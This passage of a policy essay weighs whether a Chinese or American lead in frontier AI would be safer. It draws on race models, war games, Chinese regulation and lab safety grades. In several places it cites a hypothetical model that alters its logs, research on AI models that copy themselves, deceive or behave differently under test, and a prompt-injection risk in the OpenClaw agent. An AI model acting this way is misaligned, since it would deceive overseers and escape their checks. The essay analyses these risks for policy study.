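| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Because the American lab has four times the domestic rival's enmity, the merger helps only if the American lab is more than four times as far behind the Chinese leader as the domestic rival is. If the American lab is 0.10 behind, it is already the rival that forces the leader to hurry, so the merger has no effect. If it is 0.40 behind, the merger doubles the leader's safety.

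A merger could also change the size of the lead and the level of enmity. Two labs that pooled their chips and researchers might move further ahead. If this increased the lead over the American lab from 0.10 to 0.15, the leader could maintain a safety level of about 0.19 instead of 0.125. But Americans might fear a project run by the party-state more than a private start-up. If their enmity rose from 0.8 to 1 and the lead stayed at 0.10, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.10, less than before the merger. If both changes happened, it could maintain 0.15, a small improvement.

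A useful merger is more likely than these examples suggest, because a merger would be most likely where it would help most. A lead built on chips could be wide and would leave time to centralise. After a sudden breakthrough, a merger would be less likely, but it would also do less good.

The same reasoning applies to the United States, where the leading companies' closest rivals in late 2026 were one another. Bringing them under one authority could relieve more of the pressure to race than merging Chinese labs that had an American company just behind them. A fair comparison between a Chinese lead and the current American one should therefore treat racing among American companies as a drawback of the American lead.

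### Fewer labs or one pace for all

A government could also leave its labs separate and set the same pace for all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that can be used to compare this option with having fewer labs. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. But a catastrophe at one lab ruins them all, so each lab bears only part of the danger it creates.

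The model covers the period from when AI can automate AI engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the starting assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
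| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs at one agreed pace | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs at one agreed pace, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |

Merging five labs into four does not lower the chance of catastrophe in this model, and merging three into two still leaves it above one-half. The risk falls much further if domestic labs are not racing each other, either because only one is left or because a regulator sets a common pace. The percentages depend on the scenario. If the risk with three racing labs is 25% instead of 75%, a common pace reduces it to about 4%.

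The rows with fewer labs do not quite represent mergers, because when a lab is removed from the model, its chips disappear too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the competing firms, which is closer to a merger. It also finds that having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. But giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and whether that raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. Pooling China's chips would therefore not automatically make its AI safer.

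In another version of Gan's model, every lab adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. Labs may then slow down as the number of competitors grows, but total risk still rose with each extra lab in the cases Gan calculated.

A government that ordered safety work without controlling the pace would lose part of the benefit. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising the share they use for capabilities from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common pace, the risk is 4%. Beijing's ability to move chips into alignment research, which SoerenMind counts in China's favour, would therefore reduce the risk much more if Beijing also stopped the companies from racing.

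Publication could have a similar effect to a common pace. If all the labs immediately published what they learned, none could get ahead of the others, and in the model they would slow down without a merger or a regulator. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, but only after a delay and without revealing everything about how they made them. Gan notes that delays and private research bring back some of the race, and that foreign rivals can read the published findings too.

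The 6% figure calls for caution mainly because no country would have 69 months to spare with a foreign rival close behind. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which adds such a rival, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. American companies would probably have more computing power than a Chinese leader unless China had already caught up in chips. A Chinese government that stopped all its labs with a six-month lead might therefore have about four months, or less, before an American company overtook them.

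Slowing down at home can increase the danger to the world. In Gan's calculations, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the combined chance for both countries. The limit slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. If China were the leader, its government would need to negotiate with Washington as well as control its own companies.

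### One project or several

The most detailed discussion of merging a country's AI developers concerns the West. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought found it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Its best guess was that a single project would do more harm than good, because too few people would hold too much power. This concern is mostly about who would control an aligned AI. Forethought did not expect a merger to significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, though it also put the chance of a disaster from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do.

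Forethought gives three reasons why ending the race between a country's companies might help less than it seems. Teams within a single national project might still compete, regulation could slow separate companies down, and competition can encourage safety. Companies may look for faults in each other's products, publish safety research to appear responsible, or make safer systems because customers want them.

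All of this applies to China to some extent. A merger there could end more rivalries, since China has a larger group of competing developers. But if the party-state can already give orders to its companies, it could make them slow down without merging them, so a merger would add less. The models don't establish how well it can do this or how hard the companies are racing now. Competition on safety would help only if Chinese customers and officials could tell a safer AI model from one that merely seemed safe.

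Forethought also expects that pooling computing power could speed up an American project and extend its lead, which could give it time to slow down later. This argument may be stronger for China, where good chips are scarcer and combining several small stocks could make larger training runs possible. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. If China had taken the lead through a small company's unusual method, it could easily lose that lead by absorbing the company into a ministry.

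A rival might respond with a merger of its own. Forethought worries that a single Western project would prompt China to centralise too, perhaps more efficiently. If China led and merged its labs first, American companies would have much more computing power to combine in reply. In the example above, this could bring the American lab from 0.40 behind to 0.15 behind and reduce the safety the leader could maintain to about 0.19, from 0.25 before the merger. But an American merger would be legally and politically harder, and the companies might prefer contracts with the government.

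A government that creates a project to win a race may also find it hard to slow that project down. Forethought makes this point about the United States, where politicians would have justified the merger by the need to beat China. A Chinese project would face the same problem if Xi had made staying ahead of America a national goal. Its managers might have time to investigate altered logs but be unwilling to tell their superiors they needed that time.

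Security is harder to compare. A single project has fewer systems to protect and can use the government's best defences, but it is also a more attractive target. Security matters less for Chinese labs that publish their weights, unless a merger led them to stop publishing.

Forethought thinks the choice between a single merged project and several competing ones matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is done well. It suggests, for example, keeping several companies but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This would support the argument for Chinese state control better than a full merger would, because other teams could still check the leader's work.

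### China in a war game

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising is the closest thing to a test of these arguments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among different areas of AI, including safety. Teams can keep their choices secret. If a team builds AI powerful enough to transform society, dice rolls partly determine whether it is safe.

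Players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritise aligned AI. The facilitators judged them at least as diligent about safety as those playing the United States, and more diligent than those playing companies. In games that China won, the players had often reduced safety risks as far as they could. The players representing China and its technology company often planned their moves together at one table without being told to. The facilitators believe that this unity, and the ease of nationalising Chinese companies, helped China coordinate on safety.

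This resembles the argument that a state can help by stopping its companies from racing. But some of the difference between the countries comes from the game's rules. An American team that wants to nationalise a company has to pass extra tests, which represent opposition from Congress or a legal challenge. The American government also faces an election every two turns. These may be reasonable assumptions, but a game that includes them can't provide independent evidence that China would find it easier to coordinate.

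The players' behavior is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would act. Most players came from Europe and North America. About half the games were held in Britain, one in Singapore, eight online and none in China. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and all five conference games were at meetings of effective altruists, a community with a strong interest in AI risk. If a British safety researcher plays China's leader as a careful planner, that may only show what a safety researcher would do with the leader's powers. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable portraying Western governments and companies than Chinese ones.

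The record of the games is also thin. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and then wrote about the games from memory. They completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits and would like other teams to run similar games with different kinds of players.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most powerful AI a chance to delay over safety concerns. No team accepted, including those playing China. This result is harder to attribute to the players' backgrounds, because many of them knew a good deal about AI risk and had nothing real to lose by waiting, so one would expect them to be more cautious than actual governments and companies. Central control may have made it easier for the Chinese teams to do safety work earlier in the game, but it did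 not make them willing to delay deployment.

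## How far the Chinese state controls its AI developers

Intelligence Rising has only one Chinese AI company, but China actually has several, and they put much of their effort into competing with one another. OscarD's concession about central control and the wider argument that the state could stop its developers from racing both depend on how much of this competition Beijing can end.

### A price war

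The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The nine are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have been publicly traded for years, and Z.ai and MiniMax went public in January 2026, so all five answer to shareholders as well as officials.

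*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that market forces drive China's AI industry as much as the state does, though people in Washington often picture the industry as an arm of the state. Chinese commentators call the resulting competition *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so fierce that it wears everybody down. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% cut to the price of its V4-Pro. The companies also hire away one another's best researchers, sometimes with offers in the millions.

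Local governments add to the rivalry. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments that back their own favoured companies, sometimes ones based in another province. Z.ai is a Beijing company, but in March 2025 it raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions as the reason to invest, not national security or orders from Beijing.

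Competition among Chinese AI companies resembles the race among American ones, but with thinner profits. A company that sells its model for almost nothing has little money for a safety team that might find reasons to withhold it. If such a company found three altered logs in two thousand runs, it might permanently lose customers by delaying release for a month.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described the pressure he works under in a blog post of 13 September 2026. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes parts of the post in translation. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run AI models efficiently, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within a year. He keeps working on AI anyway. He wrote that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race," since other companies' models would end his career in the same way even if he slacked off or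 sabotaged the training of a model.

That is one person's account, and Liu didn't say whether the other companies he had in mind were Chinese. He attacked Anthropic and OpenAI by name, and he does not trust them to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. Merging the Chinese labs would therefore remove only part of the pressure he describes. His post also provides some evidence of what the state controls. Liu broke off a passage about communism because he feared censors would block it, but his remarks about the race stayed online, and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered them sympathetically.

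### What the state can use

The Chinese government can compel AI companies in several ways, which take effect at different times. The timing matters because the most dangerous model may be one that is never released to the public.

The most routine control is registration. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party body that polices the internet, and pass a security assessment. The CAC can also punish a service after launch. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in 2026 it sanctioned Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. ByteDance owns both, so the CAC does not spare the largest companies. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes much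 of that year's tougher enforcement to the labelling rules.

Companies take this power seriously. According to Lee, a Chinese developer usually worries more about a violation involving politically sensitive content, which could endanger its business, than about what a future model might be able to do. But the registration requirement covers only services for the public, so a company can use an unreleased model for its own research without registering it. Some Chinese labs are moving toward this kind of use. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the model with the altered logs were doing that kind of work, the CAC might never examine it.

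Technical standards could extend the state's control further, because regulators can use even voluntary ones to decide what counts as safe. TC260, the main committee that writes China's AI safety standards, set up an AI safety group in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The group's vice-chairs come from state cybersecurity and testing bodies and a police research institute, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In February, a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. The first results it published after that covered agents that run on users' own devices. The think tank has usually not named the companies it tests, so a developer with a bad score may lose no customers. Another state-led benchmark, begun in July, addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI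 safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

The party can also influence a company from within. Its rules call for a party organisation wherever three or more members work together, and in a large company the members usually include senior managers. A party committee that cared about alignment could delay a release without any new law. Outsiders rarely learn what these committees discuss, so they can't easily tell whether any has tried to do this.

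State shareholders have more formal power, since they can vote and may appoint directors. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, for example. But state shareholders don't always share a regulator's interests. A city government that owns part of an AI company wants the company to grow, hire local people and bring the city prestige, so its representative may be the board member least likely to vote for a month's delay.

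Control over chips and computing centres is probably the strongest of these powers, because it can prevent a model from being trained at all. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide from a government that grants import approvals and owns the power grid. Beijing showed it was willing to restrict chips when it kept most Nvidia H200s out, though its reported aim was to help Chinese chipmakers. Hardware can also delay a release. *What DeepSeek V4 signals for the global AI race beyond computing*, a podcast episode hosted by Tu Yun, mentions reports that DeepSeek postponed V4 to make it suit Chinese-made chips, though the reports don't establish that officials ordered the delay. Beijing can't, however, switch off the data centres abroad where some Chinese labs train on Blackwell chips through partners.

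Finally, the state can stop people and technology from leaving. In early 2025 the press reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States. The export controls proposed in October 2026 would place similar limits on technology. Such limits help China keep a lead without slowing the work inside China, and they may make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn about alignment from colleagues abroad.

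The Chinese state can hold back almost any company it chooses. In published cases from 2025 and 2026, it intervened over labels, political content, foreign chips and foreign travel. Someone senior would have to decide to use the same powers to delay an unreleased model for an alignment test, and Chinese officials do not all want the same thing from AI.

### Ministries that want different things

Lee describes China's main argument about AI as one between control and speed, whereas the American one is between safety and speed. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, favour control. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology favour speed. Both are central to the campaign to spread AI through the economy. Local officials have their own reasons to build data centres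 and show that people are using them.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made the case for control in a September 2026 essay that named six kinds of AI risk. Rao (2026) notes in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one was a threat to the political regime. Chen first warned that hostile forces might use fake audio, video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing forgery involving a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not slower development.

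Like the censors in Shih's account, officials who followed the essay would have no clear reason to ask why a model altered its logs, and neither would an industry ministry mainly interested in how soon factories could use the model.

People in China who ask such questions have some official backing. The Ministry of Science and Technology helped issue trial rules for ethics reviews, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own framework for the most serious risks. But Lee finds that this community appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The military is unlikely to compensate for this, because its public doctrine shows little support for restraint.

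The two camps overlap. The industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules, and the CAC supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework. All these institutions also answer to the same party leadership, so Xi could settle a dispute between them quickly. But until the top leaders decide, each ministry pursues its own aim, and companies can look for the friendliest one.

### Enforcement by campaign

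Chinese regulators often enforce rules in bursts. The leadership or a central agency announces a drive against a particular problem. Local offices and companies hurry to comply, the agency publishes how many violations it has dealt with, and officials move on. Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China calls this "campaign-style enforcement" and describes it as selective and uneven.

In April 2025 the CAC began one such drive, a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and after the first phase it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. The count is some evidence of how quickly the CAC can act when it wants to, but weaker evidence of whether those products, or their successors, followed the rules a year later.

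The response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026, followed a similar pattern, though much of it was advice. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on OpenClaw's name, which raised concerns about misinformation. TC260 drafted a guide to installing and removing the agent, and an industry alliance began testing cloud providers. AI Safety in China expects the episode to speed up existing work on standards for agents.

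Within about two months, several agencies had turned their attention to a risk that few officials had discussed before. They did so because OpenClaw was already in wide use, and a model used only inside one laboratory would not draw their attention in the same way.

The larger swings in policy matter more for a Chinese lead. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how leaders judged the economy and China's technology relative to other countries. In late 2020, for example, regulators halted the financial technology company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, then disciplined much of the internet industry. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and the economy weakened, helping AI companies grow became more urgent for leaders.

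If that pattern continued, China's leaders might feel secure enough to tighten control over the country's AI labs once it had overtaken the United States. This is one of the better reasons to expect a Chinese lead to bring more state direction than exists now. It applies best to a comfortable lead in a healthy economy. If the lead were only six weeks and American companies were catching up, China's leaders would probably consider a crackdown too risky.

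Enforcement campaigns also suit some dangers better than others. A state used to sudden crackdowns might do well if preventing a loss of control took one decisive halt. But if it took years of routine testing, with someone checking each model's logs before every internal use, a regulator that works in three-month bursts would leave long gaps.

### A merger like the one in *AI 2027*

Full centralisation would go well beyond any of this. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known picture of it, in a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent lead AI development in America and China respectively.

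In the scenario, China's General Secretary has long been suspicious of software companies. In mid-2026, with DeepCent about six months behind, party hawks persuade the General Secretary that China can no longer put off the race, and the state starts to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own projects. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres. Over about a year, the best researchers move into a collective that DeepCent leads. A guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant holds a giant data centre, along with offices and homes for the staff.

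Even then, the state does not get all of China's AI computing power. The collective uses almost half, and the rest is scattered among small sites or used for tasks such as social media recommendations. The scenario was published in April 2025, so readers can compare its account of the second half of 2026 with what happened.

| | *AI 2027*, second half of 2026 | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power | About 12% | About 10% of the total added since 2022 |
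| Distance behind the best American models | About six months | About three months, judging by public models |
| Organisation | A merger around DeepCent | At least nine leading developers in competition |
| New AI chips | More than 80% go to one site | Different companies buy and use them |

Kokotajlo and colleagues came close on computing power, but the merger they predicted has not happened, so anyone who treats Chinese AI as already centralised is describing a forecast. The lack of a merger in 2026 does not rule out one in 2028, since they did not claim to know the date and wrote that much of the scenario was guesswork.

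Those who expect centralisation can point to Beijing's legal power over companies and to its latest five-year plan, which, as Lin notes, tells party organs to take "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. The state could also build its own project alongside the companies. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes one in which Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are testing a different route to AGI, through AI that interacts with its surroundings. Planners intend to extend it nationwide. Forethought also worries that a single Western project would prompt China to centralise, though this reason depends on what Washington does.

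Lin's evidence makes a merger look less likely. Beijing is already struggling to impose order on some 5,100 AI firms, and a merger would take prized companies away from the provinces that paid for them and end the competition that brought Chinese labs close to the frontier. In *AI 2027*, American technology executives warn their president that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Chinese executives could give Xi the same warning, which would be more persuasive if one of their companies had just overtaken the Americans. Shih's account of the party suggests another obstacle, since leaders who fear that somebody inside it might use AI to seize power would have to decide whom to trust with nearly all of China's AI.

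The leader in the scenario merges the labs to catch up rather than to make them more careful, and even then China stays behind. By February 2027 the guarded zone has computing power equal to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent, and the other American companies together have five times as much. The Chinese project also has to combine chips of different makes and qualities, which causes failures. So China steals the weights of OpenBrain's latest model, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and DeepCent rushes to use the stolen model for research. The race between the two countries is now worse than before, although the Chinese labs no longer race each other.

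This is fiction, but its reasoning about motives is sound. A government is most likely to force a merger when it feels behind, which is when it would least want the merged project to wait. A country that already led would have more room to be careful after merging its labs, but less reason to merge them.

### Death ceilings

Even if Xi ordered every lab to put safety first, the labs might not carry out the order. China's effort to reduce fatal accidents offers some evidence about whether they would. The American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017) recounts that by the early 2000s accidents were killing large numbers of workers in coal mines, chemical plants and other industries. In 2004 the central government gave each province a "death ceiling" for each category of accidental death. Officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to win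 promotion.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the accidental deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so a province that had a ceiling of 400 and counted honestly should be about as likely to finish the year with 402 deaths as with 398. Across many provinces and years, the distribution of totals should therefore be smooth around the ceiling. Instead, it had a sharp break there in every category.

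Fisman and Wang interpret the break as a sign that officials manipulated the numbers. An official with 398 deaths in early December could save lives by closing the most dangerous mines until January, but nobody can control accidents precisely enough to repeatedly stop just short of a limit. Officials could instead record a worker's death from injuries as a death from illness, or report a December death in January.

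The programme may still have saved lives. Deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety, which suggests that a central order works better when people close to the danger also have an incentive to carry it out. But those officials also had more reason to hide deaths, so some of the extra fall may reflect underreporting.

Coal mining is the most encouraging case. By official figures, deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from 6,027 in 2004 to 931 in 2014 while output roughly doubled, so deaths per million tonnes fell by more than 90%. Officials surely left out some deaths in both years, but to fake the whole improvement they would have had to hide more than 10,000 deaths in 2014, every one of them known to families and workmates. The ceilings don't explain all of the improvement, because the government also closed thousands of small and dangerous mines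 during those years.

Central orders can therefore change what happens on the ground, even when officials cheat a little. This lesson is harder to apply to AI. Miners' deaths are hard to overlook, and after a few thousand of them a government knows which mines are dangerous. If Beijing allowed each AI lab five serious incidents a year, and the company with the altered logs had already reported five, its managers could record the next one as a software fault, and no grieving family would contradict them. The government also couldn't spend ten years learning from disasters if one of them was irreversible.

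Closeness to the state may even weaken oversight. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that workers at Chinese companies died at higher rates when a former senior official was in top management, and that these companies had few safety inspections, if any. After fatal accidents, their share prices fell and the well-connected executives tended to leave. This suggests that connections let a company skip costly precautions but don't protect it from punishment after deaths. Such punishment would do little good after a loss of control over AI. The evidence is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that a partly state-owned AI company would be closely watched.

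State control is less likely to help if companies comply only partly. In the earlier calculation, the chance of success was 30% under free racing, 60% under a state slowdown and 20% under a state rush, so control helped if a slowdown was more than 25% likely. If companies carry out only half of the orders to slow down and otherwise race as before, an order to slow down gives an average chance of success of 45%, and control helps only if the state is more than 40% likely to give that order. Companies would comply more fully with orders to speed up, because their investors and local governments already want them to.

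Beijing has improved weak compliance before, when it made the problem a priority. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to see climate change as a serious problem of their own, and that AI safety has to become a domestic priority in the same way. During the campaign for cleaner air in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials.

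AI labs would be easier to inspect than China's thousands of factories and mines in one respect, because only about a dozen Chinese companies are near the frontier and Beijing could keep a permanent team in each. The inspectors would have to report to the central government rather than to the city that owns shares in the lab. They would also need the skill to recognise a dangerous model, and most people with that skill already work for the labs.

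## Safety research and practice in Chinese and American labs

Because the expertise is concentrated inside the labs, much depends on what they do voluntarily. OscarD's impression is that a leading Chinese project would put less effort into safety than an American one. Company practice supports this fairly well. Published research supports it less than it did two years ago, and tests for deception show little difference between Chinese and American models.

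### Fifty papers a month

Concordia AI counts Chinese papers on the safety of large models and scientific AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of 6 a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. By mid-2026 Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China*. Chinese output has therefore grown three- or fourfold since early 2024, though some of that may reflect the growth of AI research in general.

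Nobody seems to have counted such papers as carefully for the United States. Labenz estimated that Americans and other English-speaking researchers produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. China would produce about as many as they do at the low end of that range, and about a fifth as many if the figure were 300. Either way, it is no longer true that hardly anybody in China works on AI safety.

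Paper counts are weak evidence about alignment, however. In 2024 alignment was the largest category in Concordia AI's data, but it was a broad one that included work on making models forget what they had learned, on whether a model's values carry over from one language to another, and on teaching AI agents social norms. The work closest to the problem of superintelligence is scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise an AI that is better at a task than they are. *The State of AI Safety in China* found only "preliminary attempts" at this. Research on what happens inside frontier models was also scarce.

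The newer papers that Cognitive Revolution describes are closer to what worries Western researchers. Chinese teams have studied whether AI systems can copy themselves, whether they behave differently when they notice a test, and how they deceive people. One team looked for a gap between models' compliant answers and their internal representations. Another presented a way to confine hazardous abilities to separate parts of a model that a developer could switch off. Labenz thought this was essentially the same idea as a method the company AE Studio had developed with Anthropic.

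All these studies use current models, as most Western studies do. Nobody knows which of the results would hold for a system more capable than its makers, and Concordia AI's 2024 categories do not separate out the papers that address this question. The growth in Chinese research is good evidence that a leading Chinese lab could find people who understand the problem, but much weaker evidence that those people are close to solving it.

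Chinese researchers also have a guiding idea that could become a weakness. In a 2024 speech, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said that capability and safety should rise together, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Labenz takes this to mean there is little point in making safeguards much stronger than today's models need. That approach is reasonable for a product, but if AI began to speed up AI research, the leading developer would need a way to make its next system safe while its safety team was still working on the present one. The same idea, taken seriously, would also forbid a company from building a more capable model when its safeguards had fallen behind, which is stricter than anything the leading American companies now promise.

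### Where the researchers work

Most of the 11 main Chinese safety research groups that Concordia AI identified in 2024 were at universities. The groups were strong by ordinary academic standards. Eight of the 11 had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of the field by citations.

In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea could persuade one rich donor to fund them, then work on it for ten years. Cognitive Revolution traces nearly the whole Western safety field to such groups. China has no comparable non-profit sector, and its safety researchers are mostly professors with ordinary academic careers who take a practical view of the subject. Labenz asked one professor, who had published widely on AI safety, whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch.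 The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor also hadn't read *AI 2027*, because it was "too political".

A practical focus doesn't hinder most safety work, but it may hinder alignment research, which involves preparing for a system nobody has seen. A professor who needs results every year has reason to choose a problem that can be studied with today's models. But Chinese universities took up the subject faster than American ones did, and they can train more people than a handful of non-profits can. In July 2026 Tsinghua University launched an AI safety hub modelled on centres in Berkeley and London. The researchers who presented there credited several Western safety organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AISI.

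A professor at Tsinghua can't delay or block the release of a Moonshot model, though. If an American lab finds that its new model altered some logs, it often has people on staff who understand what this might mean, and some of them have a say in the release. It is hard to tell from outside how many such people Chinese companies employ. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, which is a start, but the department could be small, and it may spend all its time on banned content.

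### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit chaired by Max Tegmark, publishes the most detailed comparison of company practice, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. France's Mistral came last.

| Company | Country | Overall grade and score | Existential safety | Answered FLI's survey |
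|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | D | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | No |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | No |

The "existential safety" grade is the most relevant to loss of control. It covers a company's strategy for very capable AI, its monitoring of its own models and its technical safety research. No company did well, and Meta and xAI did no better than the Chinese companies.

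Labenz argues that two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for much of the American advantage in safety. FLI's scores partly support this. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59.

This is evidence against the view that American companies are careful because they are American, but it offers less reassurance about a Chinese lead. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two leading companies, so they would decide how to handle the first dangerous system if the United States stayed ahead. The relevant comparison is between them and whichever Chinese company might overtake them. Based on current performance, that would be Moonshot, which FLI did not grade.

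The grades have other limits. They depend largely on what companies publish, so a lab that does careful work but doesn't publish it scores badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that FLI has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. Most leading Chinese companies could make the same complaint. It would excuse a low mark for safeguards against misuse, but not the lack of a plan for a model that its own developer can't control.

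### Promises on paper

In a safety framework, a company states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Z.ai and other companies from several countries promised to publish one. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that by October 2025 compliance was patchy worldwide and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. In summer 2026, FLI still found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

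In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments closely modelled on the Seoul ones. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek did not sign the expanded version that appeared in 2025.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the best Chinese safety framework. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards, and "red lines", at which it should suspend development or release. The laboratory has also published accompanying test results. But the laboratory can bind only itself, so these lines won't delay the Chinese models most likely to reach the frontier unless Moonshot or DeepSeek adopts them.

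Labenz suggests that the frameworks are missing because setting standards in China is the government's job, and a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. FLI's reviewers called it "complete passivity" for a developer of highly advanced AI to leave everything to official guidance. Both may be right, since the arrangement works if the government's rules address the danger, but CAC registration does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

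American labs' safety frameworks bind them less than they used to. FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and FLI couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

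The American companies have written plans that they can revise under pressure, while no Chinese company has published a plan. Even a weak plan is useful, because staff know what to measure, an alarmed engineer has a document to point to, and outsiders can see when the company changes its mind. FLI could criticise Anthropic for diluting its pledge only because Anthropic had published it.

### Testing before and after release

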